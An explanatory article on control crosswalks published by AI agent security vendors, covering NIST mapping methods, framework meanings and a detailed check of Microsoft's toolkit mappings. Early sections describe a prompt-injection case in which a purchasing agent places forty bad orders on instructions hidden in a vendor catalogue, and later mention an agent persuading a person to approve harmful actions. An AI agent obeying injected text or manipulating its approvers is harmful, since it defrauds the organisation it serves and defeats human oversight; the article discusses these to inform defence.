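# Control crosswalks and assurance claims in AI agent security products

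## What control crosswalks are and why AI agent security vendors publish them

A control crosswalk is a table that maps items in one list of security requirements to items in another. Vendors of AI agent security products now publish their own crosswalks, which map what a product does to entries in a recognised framework such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001.

Speakeasy, for example, sells a "control plane" for AI agents, software that sits between the agents and their tools and blocks risky actions or holds them until a person acknowledges them. Its *ISO 27001 for agentic AI* matches each of fourteen controls from that standard to the product capability that "implements" it. Tabs on *NIST 800-53 for agentic AI* do the same for SOC 2 and for NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Speakeasy also says, under the words "Certified and audited"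 at the foot of the ISO page, that the product itself meets the standards it helps customers enforce.

The table shows that Speakeasy believes its product has features relevant to fourteen controls. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the product stops attacks or that installing it would make the buyer's own company compliant with ISO 27001, though a buyer in a hurry could conclude both.

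### AI agents and the products that guard them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as searching a database, sending an email or placing an order. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software, so vendors' tables often mention "MCP servers".

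Prompt injection, the attack that most worries people in this field, is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a manufacturer's purchasing agent that reads stock levels, compares quotes and places orders of up to 50,000 rupees. It places forty bad orders because the instruction to buy comes from a vendor's catalogue page, not from the human buyer. The agent's identity is valid, its role allows it to order, and the orders go out in business hours, so they break no ordinary access control rule. Darapaneni et al. also hold that no known mitigation eliminates prompt injection, so a product that claims to address it can at best make it rarer or limit the damage.

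An agent security product is software, sold or given away, that restricts, monitors or filters what AI agents do. Filters read text entering or leaving the model. The filter described in Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* screens user input, tool responses and tool descriptions for injected instructions. Gateways sit between the agent and its tools and allow, refuse or hold each tool call. Speakeasy's product works largely this way. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a free, open-source package whose policy engine also works this way.

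Identity and permission layers give each agent its own credentials and limit what those credentials open. Ping Identity's *Agent Gateway* belongs here as much as among the gateways, and product names are a poor guide to what products do. Monitors record what agents did and raise alerts, but *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) points out that a record made after a tool call runs cannot stop the call from taking effect. Many products combine several of these functions. A crosswalk might list a monitor and a gateway beside the same logging control, though only the gateway can prevent an action.

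### Controls, frameworks and the words for proof

A control is a technical or organisational safeguard meant to reduce a stated risk. Examples include a gateway rule that blocks payments above a limit and a policy that two people must approve each new supplier. A framework is a published list of security outcomes, criteria or controls. A crosswalk is a table that links items in one list to related items in another, where the relation can range from loose relevance to near-equivalence. Vendors often call this table a "mapping", which is a broader term.

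Vendors' pages tend to mention attestations and certifications close to crosswalks. An attestation is an accountant's signed opinion on an organisation's statement about itself. A certification is a certification body's statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. Both can provide assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim, because somebody outside the company has examined evidence for it. A vendor can publish a crosswalk without any outside review. Sill, whose software authorises purchases and other actions by agents, tells customers with unusual frankness in *Compliance* that its mappings are its own reading of the public frameworks, and that it holds neither a SOC 2 attestation nor an ISO 27001 certification.

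### The frameworks vendors cite most

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the **NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0** in February 2024. It lists cybersecurity outcomes for a whole organisation under six headings: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the framework is not a checklist and requires no particular product, and NIST offers no certification or endorsement for it. Private schemes offer certificates instead, including one from the Secure Controls Framework, which published *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST CSF 2.0)*.

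A **SOC 2** report is an accountant's attestation about the controls at a company that provides services to others. The accountant examines those controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The term "SOC 2 certified" is strictly speaking inaccurate, because an attestation is not a certification.

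**ISO/IEC 27001** sets requirements for an information security management system, which comprises the risk assessments, policies, audits and reviews an organisation uses to decide what to protect and to check that it is doing so. Its Annex A is a reference list of 93 controls, from which the organisation selects according to its risks. Certification bodies certify organisations against the standard, but Darapaneni and colleagues call such a certificate "evidence of a management system, not of security".

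**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. An organisation that builds or uses AI systems must assess and treat the risks they bring and consider their impact on people. Organisations can be certified to this standard too, and the certificate covers the management system rather than any one model or agent.

The **NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)** is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, build, use or evaluate AI. It has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. There is no official certificate for it.

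The **CIS Controls** are a prioritised list of safeguards maintained by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. They are divided into three implementation groups so that a small organisation knows where to begin, and they are the most concrete of the general security lists. Organisations mostly assess themselves against the controls, and no certificate comparable to the ISO one is in general use.

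OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of web application risks, released the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. It lists ten risks, from agent goal hijack (ASI01) to rogue agents (ASI10), most of which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) tie to real incidents. The list is not an audit standard, although OWASP announced an "Adoption Challenge" alongside it that was to include some form of certification.

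All seven deal with organisations or risks, and none is a test that a tool-call filter can pass, though some newer schemes, such as AIUC-1, do set requirements specifically for AI agents. Some vendors' claims are therefore plainly wrong. SafeClaw is a small tool that checks agents' actions before they run. In *AI Agent Compliance Requirements*, its vendor states that the product "satisfies requirements across all listed frameworks", including ISO 27001 and the NIST AI RMF. ISO 27001 requires an organisation's managers to review its security arrangements, which software cannot do for them. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance, so it has no requirements for a product to satisfy.

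### Four questions to ask about any control

A claim that a product "covers" a control could mean several things, and it helps to separate them.

1. **Is the control present?** Does the feature exist in the version the buyer would get?
2. **Is it suitably designed?** If it worked exactly as described, would it reduce the risk in question?
3. **Did it run?** Did it operate as described, on the systems that matter, over a stated period? Auditors call this operating effectiveness.
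4. **Does it stop the harm?** When somebody attacks, does the harmful action still go through?

The purchasing agent shows how much the answers can differ. All forty of its orders were wrong, even though its access controls were present, reasonably designed to keep unauthorised users out, and ran on every order. An auditor who sampled the logs would have found no problems.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose a different control for this case, a gateway rule that stops the agent from taking a consequential action on its own when the instruction came from material it retrieved. They argue that this rule alone would have stopped the first bad order. They acknowledge that the design depends on the software running the agent labeling the source of each instruction correctly, and on reviewers not approving held actions by reflex. The second condition is demanding, because when they ran their full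 policy over 84 combinations of action, value and instruction source, 42 went to a human for review and only 7 went ahead automatically. A buyer would have to test whether tired reviewers would catch a planted order.

A crosswalk addresses only whether a control is present. Soldani (2026) introduces his own crosswalk in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, by warning that "a control being present is not evidence that it is effective". Even the claim that a control is present often depends on the vendor's word, interpreted generously. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* rates coverage of the safeguard "establish and maintain a data management process" as "Full", and supports the rating with a document that describes a data format. That document might help people in the buyer's organisation carry out such a process, but it cannot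 provide full coverage because they still have to do the work.

Microsoft also describes its toolkit as the first to address all ten of OWASP's agentic risks, and names a feature for each. The feature for goal hijacking is a classifier that assesses an agent's intent, but the mapping does not show how often attackers get past it. OWASP discouraged claims of full coverage for its 2021 list of web application risks, calling them "simply untrue", because no tool can detect or prevent some of those risks, such as insecure design. That warning may not apply to the agentic list, and "address" is a weaker word than "cover". But the agentic list has at least one similar entry, in which a persuasive agent talks a person into approving something harmful. Microsoft addresses this risk with an approval workflow, where an agent could still persuade the person to approve the action. In *Compliance*, Microsoft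 labels all these mappings "internal self-assessments, not third-party certifications" and asks users to report any that do not match the code.

Even two of the more careful mappings in the field contain errors. Soldani found incorrect ISO/IEC 42001 clause numbers in seven rows of his own table, and he could not check his ISO 27001 control numbers because the standard is behind a paywall. Sill lists OWASP's ASI01 as "Memory Poisoning", but it is agent goal hijack. Buyers should expect other mappings to be less accurate.

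### Why vendors publish them, and what they are good for

Vendors publish crosswalks mostly because buyers ask. Before a large company buys software, its security team usually sends the vendor a questionnaire, and many of the questions use a framework's terms. According to *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026), enterprise buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 audits and other compliance evidence to judge vendors. Vendors openly describe the commercial motive. MintMCP, which sells a gateway, writes that SOC 2 audits and similar documents "can reduce procurement friction", and Composio, which published *What your agent stack must prove for ISO 42001*, offers pre-filled compliance documents for vendor evaluations. Sill says it chose its four frameworks because they are the smallest set that covers what reviewers ask about. Free projects also publish crosswalks.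 Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes an open-source agent firewall with mappings to SOC 2, NIST 800-53 and several other lists.

The other reason vendors publish crosswalks is to help customers with audits. A company with an ISO 27001 certificate has to keep showing assessors that its controls work, and once its staff start using agents, the assessors may ask how those controls apply to the agents. In Speakeasy's *Controls reference*, an unnamed security executive describes a recent ISO 27001 assessment that found gaps in the company's AI controls. The anecdote comes from a seller, but it is plausible. A table showing which of the product's records relate to each control saves the customer's compliance team some searching. As Sill notes, the customer's auditor still decides what to accept.

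Crosswalks are useful for this kind of work, and many organisations with no product to sell publish them. NIST calls its crosswalks "Informative References" and uses them to link each CSF outcome to specific recommendations in other documents. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 AI security risks to controls in 25 frameworks, so a team worried about one risk can find the relevant requirements without reading all 25. The *AI Governance Framework* from FINOS, an open-source group for the finance industry, does something similar for banks facing several sets of rules.

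Crosswalks also save duplicate work. Speakeasy notes that the capability column in its NIST 800-53 table carries the same text as the one in its ISO 27001 table. This is sensible because one export of tool-call logs can serve the logging controls in both frameworks, so the customer only has to gather it once. But the second table adds no new evidence about the product, so mappings to eight frameworks do not amount to eight separate checks.

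Perhaps the best use of a crosswalk is to find what a product leaves undone. For each OWASP risk, Lakera lists what its filter and its configuration checks contribute and what remains with the customer's own architecture. For unexpected code execution (ASI05), the filter can flag dangerous behaviour and restrict tools, but the customer still has to run code in a sandbox or switch code execution off where it is not needed. For messages between agents (ASI07), the product inspects only what the customer routes through it, and the customer has to prove which agent sent a message. A buyer can copy the customer's responsibilities into the list of work to finish before the agents go live.

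## How a crosswalk is built and what each kind of link means

Each row of a crosswalk links two items, and its value to a buyer depends on what the link means. Speakeasy's tables use "implements". Other vendors use "covers", "addresses" or "supports", and a table may also list the two items side by side without stating how they are related. NIST publishes a method for making these links and a small vocabulary for labelling them. A buyer can use that vocabulary to work out what a row commits the vendor to.

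*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), which specialists mostly know as NIST IR 8477, sets out the method for building a crosswalk. Anyone who wants NIST to host a mapping in its catalogue of Online Informative References (OLIR) has to follow this method, but a vendor can post a table on its own website without doing so.

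NIST complains that many mappings never state how their two items are related. Scarfone and colleagues imagine a row that links a standard's "Identity Governance" control to AC-2, the account management control in NIST SP 800-53. The two controls might be equivalent or just overlap, or one might help achieve the other, be a prerequisite for it, or be part of it. A reader who needs to know which has to open both documents and work it out, so the row saves only a little searching.

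### Stating the purpose

Before mapping anything, the mapper writes down the use case. NIST lists five assumptions that usually belong in it, starting with who will use the mapping and why they would want it. A row that helps a compliance officer find log files may mislead an engineer choosing a gateway, and vice versa.

The mapper also states which kinds of item the mapping compares, and at what level of detail. SP 800-53 sorts its controls into 20 families, and mapping a product to families is much quicker than mapping it to individual controls, but less useful. A vendor with one permission feature can truthfully link it to the Access Control family, and the buyer learns almost nothing from that link. The finest level isn't always right either, because mapping a thousand small items can take too long. NIST also wants mappers to explain how the two sources relate overall. This matters a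 lot for agent security products, because a row usually links a piece of software to something an organisation does.

The remaining decisions are the direction of the mapping and how exhaustive to make it. In most cases, NIST advises against an exhaustive mapping and recommends recording only the strongest direct links, because including every indirect or tenuous one produces so many that they lose their value. A vendor's table with 200 rows may therefore be less useful than one with 20.

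Soldani provides a crosswalk to seventeen frameworks. He tells readers to use it when an auditor or customer asks which control addresses a requirement and what evidence the organisation holds.

### The four styles of link

Next the mapper chooses a relationship style, a fixed convention for describing links. NIST defines four and leaves room for custom ones.

The simplest kind of link is the concept crosswalk, which records that two items are related "without any additional characterization of that relationship". NIST recommends it for pointing readers to further information, for linking very different kinds of items, and for mappers who are short of time. Vendors call any mapping table a crosswalk, so "plain crosswalk" is a clearer name for NIST's narrow sense. When a vendor prints two columns without stating how they relate, a buyer can conclude only that the items in each row are related,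 not that one satisfies the other.

A structural mapping records the hierarchy inside a source. In the CSF, for example, Functions contain Categories, which contain Subcategories. These links are indisputable, but they don't show whether the child is necessary to achieve the parent. Helping with one Subcategory doesn't by itself mean that a product addresses the Category above it.

Set theory mapping compares the content of two items, A and B, and has five relations:

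- **Subset of:** B contains everything in A and more.
- **Superset of:** A contains everything in B and more.
- **Equal:** A and B have the same content, though perhaps not the same words.
- **Intersects with:** A and B overlap, but each has something the other lacks.
- **No relationship:** A and B have no content in common.

The mapper must also give a rationale. A syntactic rationale compares the items' wording, a semantic one compares their meaning, and a functional one compares the results of carrying them out. The choice of rationale can change the relationship the mapper records. For example, CSF 1.1 and NIST's Privacy Framework each have an item on managing identities and credentials, worded almost identically except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". The two items intersect when compared syntactically but are equal when compared semantically, provided both documents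 mean the same people. NIST considers this style of mapping best for similar documents, such as two versions of a standard. OSCAL, NIST's machine-readable format for control data, also uses it.

Supportive mapping shows how one item helps achieve another, so it suits products best. It has six types. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | A helps achieve B, in whole or in part, alone or with other things | A gateway's log of tool calls supports a requirement to keep audit records |
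| Is supported by | B helps achieve A | A gateway's rules for each agent are supported by the customer's list of its agents |
| Identical | A and B have exactly the same wording | A vendor's policy template copies a requirement word for word |
| Equivalent | A and B have the same meaning in different words | The template paraphrases the requirement and loses nothing |
| Contrary | Part of A contradicts part of B | A monitor keeps full prompts for a year, and a privacy rule demands deletion after 30 days |
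| No relationship | A and B are unrelated, or too weakly related for another type | A prompt filter and a requirement for fire suppression |

A mapper can add one of three properties to the relationship types "supports" and "is supported by", and the property gives a buyer more information than the type does. "Example of" means the supporting item is one way to achieve the supported item, which the organisation could also achieve in other ways. "Integral to" means the supporting item is a component of the supported item, so the organisation cannot do without it. "Precedes" means the supporting item has to come first but is not part of the supported item.

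A single function can need different labels for closely related outcomes. In one of NIST's examples, from a project on connecting devices to a network, a certificate authority (the service that signs devices' certificates) supports two neighbouring CSF outcomes. Its link to the outcome on managing credentials is labelled "example of", because signing is one mechanism for verifying and revoking credentials. The other outcome is about binding identities to credentials, and the link is labelled "integral to" because the signed certificate does the binding.

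None of these labels measures how much a feature contributes. A feature that provides a tenth of what an outcome requires and one that provides all of it both "support" the outcome. Ratings such as "Full", which Microsoft uses in its toolkit mappings, are a separate judgment.

### Labelling a tool allowlist

For example, a gateway may use an allowlist to let an agent call only approved tools. A natural match in CSF 2.0 is outcome PR.AA-05, under which an organisation defines access permissions in a policy, manages, enforces and reviews them, and follows the principles of least privilege and separation of duties.

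The allowlist enforces permissions, and a carefully drawn list helps with least privilege. The organisation could also enforce permissions in other ways, such as giving the agent credentials that work only for approved tools, so the accurate label is "supports (example of)". "Equal" or "equivalent" would be wrong because people still have to do most of what the outcome describes, including writing and reviewing the policy. "Integral to" would be right only if the requirement itself called for restricting agents to approved tools, as a rule written for AI agents might. An inventory of tools "precedes" the allowlist, since nobody can sensibly approve tools they don't know about.

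NIST suggests writing a full sentence that names both items, which is a good way to check any row in a vendor's crosswalk. For example, "The allowlist is one way of achieving PR.AA-05" is too strong, but adding "in part" makes it true.

Set relations are a poor fit for the allowlist and PR.AA-05. Compared by function, the allowlist is a "subset of" the outcome, which includes enforcing permissions and much else. NIST's table for converting set relations into supportive ones changes "subset of" to "supports (integral to)". That is reasonable when a clause in one standard is part of a bigger clause in another. For the allowlist, it would produce the false claim that no organisation can achieve PR.AA-05 without one. NIST does tell users to consider the context before converting. A buyer who sees "integral to" beside a product feature should ask why the feature is considered necessary.

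The last step is to evaluate all the pairs in this way and document the results. NIST advises mappers to start with a representative sample and have other experts review it, which reduces individual bias. It also advises them to record a reason for every link. Fernandes, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping and Integrating Security and Risk Standards*, reviewed 25 papers and found that the usual methods are cumbersome and produce a single table without the reasoning behind it. The papers also described benefits of mapping, including easier audits.

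A listing in NIST's catalogue is limited evidence that a mapping is accurate. Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) explain in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* that the mapped "document" can be a product or a service, so a vendor may submit a mapping of its own product. NIST checks the submission against its specification and opens it to public comment for 30 days. But if NIST does not own the mapped document, it does not validate the mapper's assertions, and it labels the entry "unilateral". Mappers can score the strength of each link, but the scores are subjective and NIST prescribes no method for them. Keller and colleagues also state that using these references does not demonstrate or certify compliance.

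### Why links do not chain

Joining two mappings does not necessarily produce a valid third one. If a product maps to SOC 2, and SOC 2 maps to ISO 27001, the product's mapping to ISO 27001 still has to be checked.

Suppose requirement B has ten elements and the product covers four of them. Requirement C shares five elements with B. How much of C does the product cover?

For example, suppose B has ten elements, of which the product covers 1 to 4 and C shares five. The product covers four elements of C if the shared elements are 1 to 5, but none if they are 6 to 10, so the counts show only that the overlap is between zero and four. In general, if the product covers *p* of B's *n* elements and C shares *s* of them, the overlap is at least *p* + *s* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and *s*. In the example, the product would have to cover at least six elements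 of B to guarantee that it covers one element of C. C may also have many elements outside B, and the chain gives no information about those. A plain crosswalk doesn't give the counts, so it can't be used to calculate even these bounds.

Some links can be chained in principle. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, and equality carries over in the same way. These inferences hold only if both mappers used the same rationale and understood B in the same way, which a buyer can rarely check. Scarfone and colleagues warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, because each mapping has its own use case and reflects its mappers' assumptions. The OLIR catalogue can generate chained links automatically, but Keller and colleagues describe these as neither verified nor authoritative. They add that implementing one item does not imply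 compliance with the other, even when the relationship is "equal".

Chains are still a good way to find candidates. Keller and colleagues start from one requirement in SP 800-171, a NIST standard for protecting sensitive government information held by outside organisations. They follow it through an SP 800-53 control to four CSF Subcategories. An analyst can then read those four closely instead of searching the whole framework.

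Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, tried chaining on a larger scale to link the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, to 73 tasks that protect the software supply chain. They found 125 possible paths through other frameworks, but only 17 had usable data. One chain ran through SP 800-53 and NIST's framework for secure software development, and linked attacks on unsecured credentials to automated security scanning. The link has some basis, since a scanner can find a password left in code. But the first version of the mapping kept a link only if at least three of four mapping methods produced it, and this one is not in the final table.

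### How far mappers disagree

Besides chaining, Hamer and colleagues used a language model, ATT&CK's own list of mitigations, and 106 reports on three real attacks. The four methods produced 4,458 different candidate links, but only 251 came from three or more methods. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.1. Some disagreement is expected because the methods draw on different evidence, but a mapping made by one method would still have looked very different from a mapping made by another.

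People agree much more when they judge the same pairs from the same definitions. Two researchers on the project independently judged 437 of the leftover candidates and disagreed on 26. Their Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was 0.85. Most of their agreements were rejections, and the team accepted 79 candidates, although at least two methods had proposed each of the 437.

For *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026), two security researchers each judged whether two organisations' written policies covered 1,007 controls from SP 800-53. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other, which counts as substantial. Most disagreements were about whether coverage was full or partial, a distinction that vendors' coverage ratings depend on.

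Some high agreement figures depend heavily on the mapping procedure. Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan (2025), in *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK's Mitigations*, recorded only four disagreements when they mapped the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. One of them drafted the mapping and the other two reviewed it. They would probably have disagreed more if each had mapped the law independently.

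The mapper's strictness can greatly affect how much coverage is found. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers write for a coding agent in plain language, and measures how many match a control built into the agent's software. An automatic classifier found a match for 16.6% of 870 rules. One person applying a loose standard to a sample of 180 put the share at 14.3%. When two people applied a strict standard, labelling separately and then settling their differences, the share fell by more than two-thirds to 4.4%, although the agent was the same. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two human estimates do not overlap.

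Published mappings of SOC 2 to SP 800-53 differ just as widely. AICPA, the accountants' institute that owns the SOC 2 criteria, publishes one with 385 pairs, each linking a criterion to a control. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* includes 135 of those pairs, or 35%. The Art of Service, a vendor, advertises more than 862 "candidate mappings" between the same two documents on its *Cross-Framework Mapping* page.

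These counts measure different things. AICPA lists every related control, which is close to a plain crosswalk. Open Security Architecture was stricter and listed a control only if at least two of three AI ratings named it. AI models rated each of the 61 criteria three times, with each rater working alone from AICPA's text and the control statements. Each rating also included an estimate of how much of the criterion an organisation would satisfy by adopting all of those controls, and the published coverage figure is the median of the three estimates. The 35% therefore mostly shows how much a count depends on the threshold, and it does not show that AICPA's other 250 links are wrong.

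Voting removes a control that only one of the three raters named, but it cannot remove a mistake that all three share, and AI models may well share mistakes. The published method includes no human ratings to compare the votes with, and the coverage estimates come from reading texts, not from examining any organisation. Open Security Architecture publishes how it made the mapping. It found no SOC 2 crosswalk registered with NIST when it checked on 1 November 2026.

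An older version of Open Security Architecture's mapping gave average coverage of 65.5% across 122 clauses. It had twice as many rows because it counted some of the explanatory points under the criteria separately. It listed 15% coverage for succession planning, next to a note that SP 800-53 has no direct control for it.

### Mappings made by machines

The automatic method that takes the least effort links two items when their wording is similar enough. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) used it to link 31 security sources to a model of the security work that software engineers do, which produced 18,673 links. Farinha then checked 30 of these links and 30 from a second mapping, which scripts had drafted and Farinha had reviewed. Among the links to the model's security objectives, 63% of the automatic ones were wrong, compared with 17% of the reviewed ones. The 17% may be too low because Farinha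 was checking a mapping he or she had already reviewed. Even at that rate, if errors are independent, both links in a two-step chain are right only 69% of the time.

Farinha also withdrew an earlier result, for a reason that is useful when reading vendors' accuracy figures. Earlier papers reported that the automatic links agreed with outside references for 97% to 100% of items, but when Farinha shuffled the pairs at random, the same measure still gave 97% to 98%. Random pairs scored this high because the measure counted an item as agreeing if any of its links fell into the same broad domain as any link of its partner. There were only ten domains, and a typical item had links in about half of them.

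A stricter test of the reviewed mapping used 138 pairs of items that NIST's secure development framework treats as related. The mapping assigned both items to the same main objective in 42.8% of pairs, compared with 8.7% when the pairs were shuffled at random. A vendor that advertises 98% agreement should be able to state what random pairing would score.

The same caution applies to language models. The model Hamer and colleagues chose gave the same answer as two human mappers on 82% of 150 sampled pairs. But the team's final mapping links only about 2% of all possible pairs, so a model that always answered "no" might have scored as well. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) compared how three people and several language models scored the similarity of AI safety documents. The models' scores differed from the people's by one to two points on average, and that gap varied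 by up to 0.7 points between models.

In *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a link between two requirements, and a deterministic validator, an ordinary program that always gives the same result for the same input, decides whether to accept it. The validator checks that both requirement identifiers exist, that the type of link is permitted, and that the link is consistent with NIST's published references. It flags a link that fails any of these checks as a probable hallucination.

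Checking identifiers is easy and catches clause numbers that a model has invented. It would not catch a mistake like Sill's, which gives the real identifier ASI01 the wrong name. The comparison with NIST is only as good as NIST's references, many of which are plain crosswalks. Consistency with those shows that two requirements are related, but not that meeting one satisfies the other. A correct link that NIST never recorded may fail the check, and a new product feature will usually have no NIST reference to compare with.

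The evidence for AspisAI is thin so far. It holds 26 requirements, and the team compared seven of its mappings with NIST's references. Four matched exactly, and the other three pointed to different controls in the same ISO family, which the team does not count as errors. These results cover only AspisAI's curated mappings. The team has not yet tested the language model's proposals at scale.

While testing for weaknesses, the team also found that AspisAI accepts unsubstantiated declarations as evidence. In one demonstration, the program compares a recorded figure for multi-factor login coverage, 95% of accounts, with a 90% threshold. It then reports compliance with requirements in ISO 27001, the CSF and the British scheme Cyber Essentials, so an error in that one figure could make all three results wrong.

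## Checking a product's published mapping row by row

A buyer can check a vendor's mapping at a desk, with the framework's own text open beside it and without installing anything. The check has six steps:

1. Find out how many items the framework contains and how many of them the vendor counted.
2. See whether the vendor's rows sit at the level where the framework states its requirements, or at a broader one.
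3. Add up the ratings in the table and compare them with the vendor's summary.
4. Ask of each row whether any product could meet the requirement, or whether people have to.
5. Read the requirement in the framework owner's words and compare it with the feature.
6. Look for evidence that the feature has an effect.

The Agent Governance Toolkit is a good product to practise on because Microsoft publishes so much about it. Microsoft lists fourteen mappings, to frameworks ranging from the CIS Controls to South Korea's AI law. The three examined here, to the CIS Controls, the NIST AI RMF and OWASP's agentic risks, all open with a disclaimer that organisations should carry out their own assessments with qualified auditors. Two cite source files, sometimes with line numbers. Microsoft also acknowledges gaps in all three and suggests what to do about them. Few vendors give a buyer this much to check,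 and many of the errors described here are visible only because Microsoft published this detail.

### Counting the rows

Microsoft's CIS Controls page opens with a summary that doesn't match the table under it.

| | Microsoft's summary | Count of Microsoft's table |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 42 | 54 |
| Full | 28 | 35 |
| Partial | 10 | 13 |
| Gap | 4 | 4 |
| Not applicable | not given | 2 |
| CIS Controls | 18 "assessed" | 14 with at least one row |

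The mismatch doesn't inflate Microsoft's coverage. Excluding the two rows marked not applicable, the table rates 35 of 52 safeguards "Full", the same 67% as in the summary. Someone probably added rows without updating the summary. The figure of 18 controls matters more, because the table has no rows for Control 9 (email and web browsers), Control 12 (network infrastructure), Control 15 (service providers) or Control 18 (penetration testing). Microsoft may have looked at those four and found nothing relevant, but readers can't tell whether it did.

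A buyer also needs to know the denominator of the 67%. CIS version 8.1 has 153 safeguards. The 35 full ratings equal 23% of that total, and 99 safeguards have no row in the mapping.

Treating 23% as a grade would be unfair, because nobody expects an agent toolkit to provide every safeguard. One safeguard under Control 9, for example, stops outsiders from forging a company's email address. Microsoft limits its table to safeguards it considers relevant to AI agents, but a vendor that decides what is relevant can raise its coverage figure by leaving out whatever its product doesn't help with.

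Some of the missing safeguards do look relevant. Under Control 15, a company should list, assess and monitor its service providers, and a company that runs agents usually depends on an outside model provider. Under Safeguard 3.8, it should document how data flows. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes an agent that retrieves a confidential HR document with a search tool and then summarises it in a Slack message, both of which are permitted. The toolkit checks each action separately and can't detect that confidential data has reached the wrong channel.

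Buyers can identify the relevant safeguards without relying on the vendor. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) goes through version 8.1 of the CIS Controls and interprets the safeguards that apply to agents, and a separate CIS workbook lets a team filter safeguards by function and asset type. A buyer can use both to mark the safeguards missing from the vendor's mapping.

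### Checking the level of detail

Microsoft reports in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) that it assessed the toolkit against "all 19 subcategories" of the framework and found 12 fully addressed, 7 partially addressed and no gaps. But Microsoft rated the framework's 19 categories, which NIST groups under four functions and divides into 72 subcategories.

GOVERN 1, for example, covers whether an organisation has its policies and processes for AI risk in place. Microsoft rates it "Fully Addressed", with no gaps, and lists 17 supporting components. Most are policy engines, meaning software that decides whether to allow an agent's action. NIST hosts a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 that works one level down, at the subcategories. GOVERN 1.3 calls for processes that determine how much risk management an organisation needs, given its risk tolerance. GOVERN 1.5 calls for the organisation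 to plan periodic reviews, decide how often they happen and define who is responsible. A policy engine does neither, so if Microsoft had given each subcategory its own row, these two would have been gaps, or partial at best.

Mapping at a broad level can also hide a product's strengths. Microsoft gives MEASURE 2, the category on evaluating AI systems, a single "partial" rating. That category has thirteen subcategories, and the toolkit may do better on the one covering security and resilience than on the others, but a buyer can't tell that from one rating.

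Microsoft's rating rules almost guarantee that the mapping shows no gaps. A category counts as a gap only if "no code or documentation" addresses it, so one relevant document is enough to avoid the label. Microsoft rates GOVERN 3, which concerns the diversity and expertise of the people who manage AI risk, as "partial" because of files such as the project's contribution guide and code of conduct. Those files are about the people who write the toolkit and have no bearing on who manages AI risk at the buyer's company.

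The summary total is slightly off here too, because the rows contain 13 full ratings and 6 partial ones. The error is probably in MEASURE 3, which covers tracking risks. Microsoft rates it full but notes that the toolkit keeps its record of each agent's normal behaviour only in memory and loses it when the session ends. Under Microsoft's rules, a documented limitation makes a rating partial. Changing that row to partial would make the summary correct.

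The same page lists "4/5 criteria addressed" for the toolkit under SOC 2, but AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) has five categories, not five criteria. The 61 criteria that Open Security Architecture rated are spread unevenly across those categories: 33 in security, 18 in privacy, 5 in processing integrity, 3 in availability and 2 in confidentiality.

"Four out of five" could therefore describe very different levels of coverage. If the toolkit addresses every criterion in four categories, the total is 59 when the missing category is confidentiality, but only 28 when it is security. If addressing one criterion is enough to count a category, the total could be as low as four. A buyer who sees coverage counted out of a small number such as five should look up how many requirements the framework has.

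### Asking whether a product could meet the requirement

Many safeguards require people to do something. According to CYRISMA's *What's new in the CIS Critical Controls Version 8.1?*, the current version of the CIS Controls labels each safeguard by asset type. One type is "Documentation", which includes plans, policies, processes and procedures. A product alone is unlikely to meet a safeguard with that label, so a buyer can check those rows first.

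Ten of the 35 safeguards that Microsoft rates full require the organisation to have a process, such as one for granting access, managing vulnerabilities, managing audit logs or responding to incidents. CIS usually wants the process written down and reviewed every year. Software can carry out part of such a process, and CIS prefers automation for granting and revoking access, but someone at the organisation still has to decide who should have access to what.

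Microsoft applies this reasoning inconsistently. It rates safeguard 17.1, naming the people who manage incidents, as a gap because this is an "organizational responsibility". But it rates 17.8, "conduct post-incident reviews", as full because the toolkit includes a template for them. Both safeguards depend on work by the company's staff. The template helps with that work but doesn't complete it, so "partial" would be a fair rating for 17.8.

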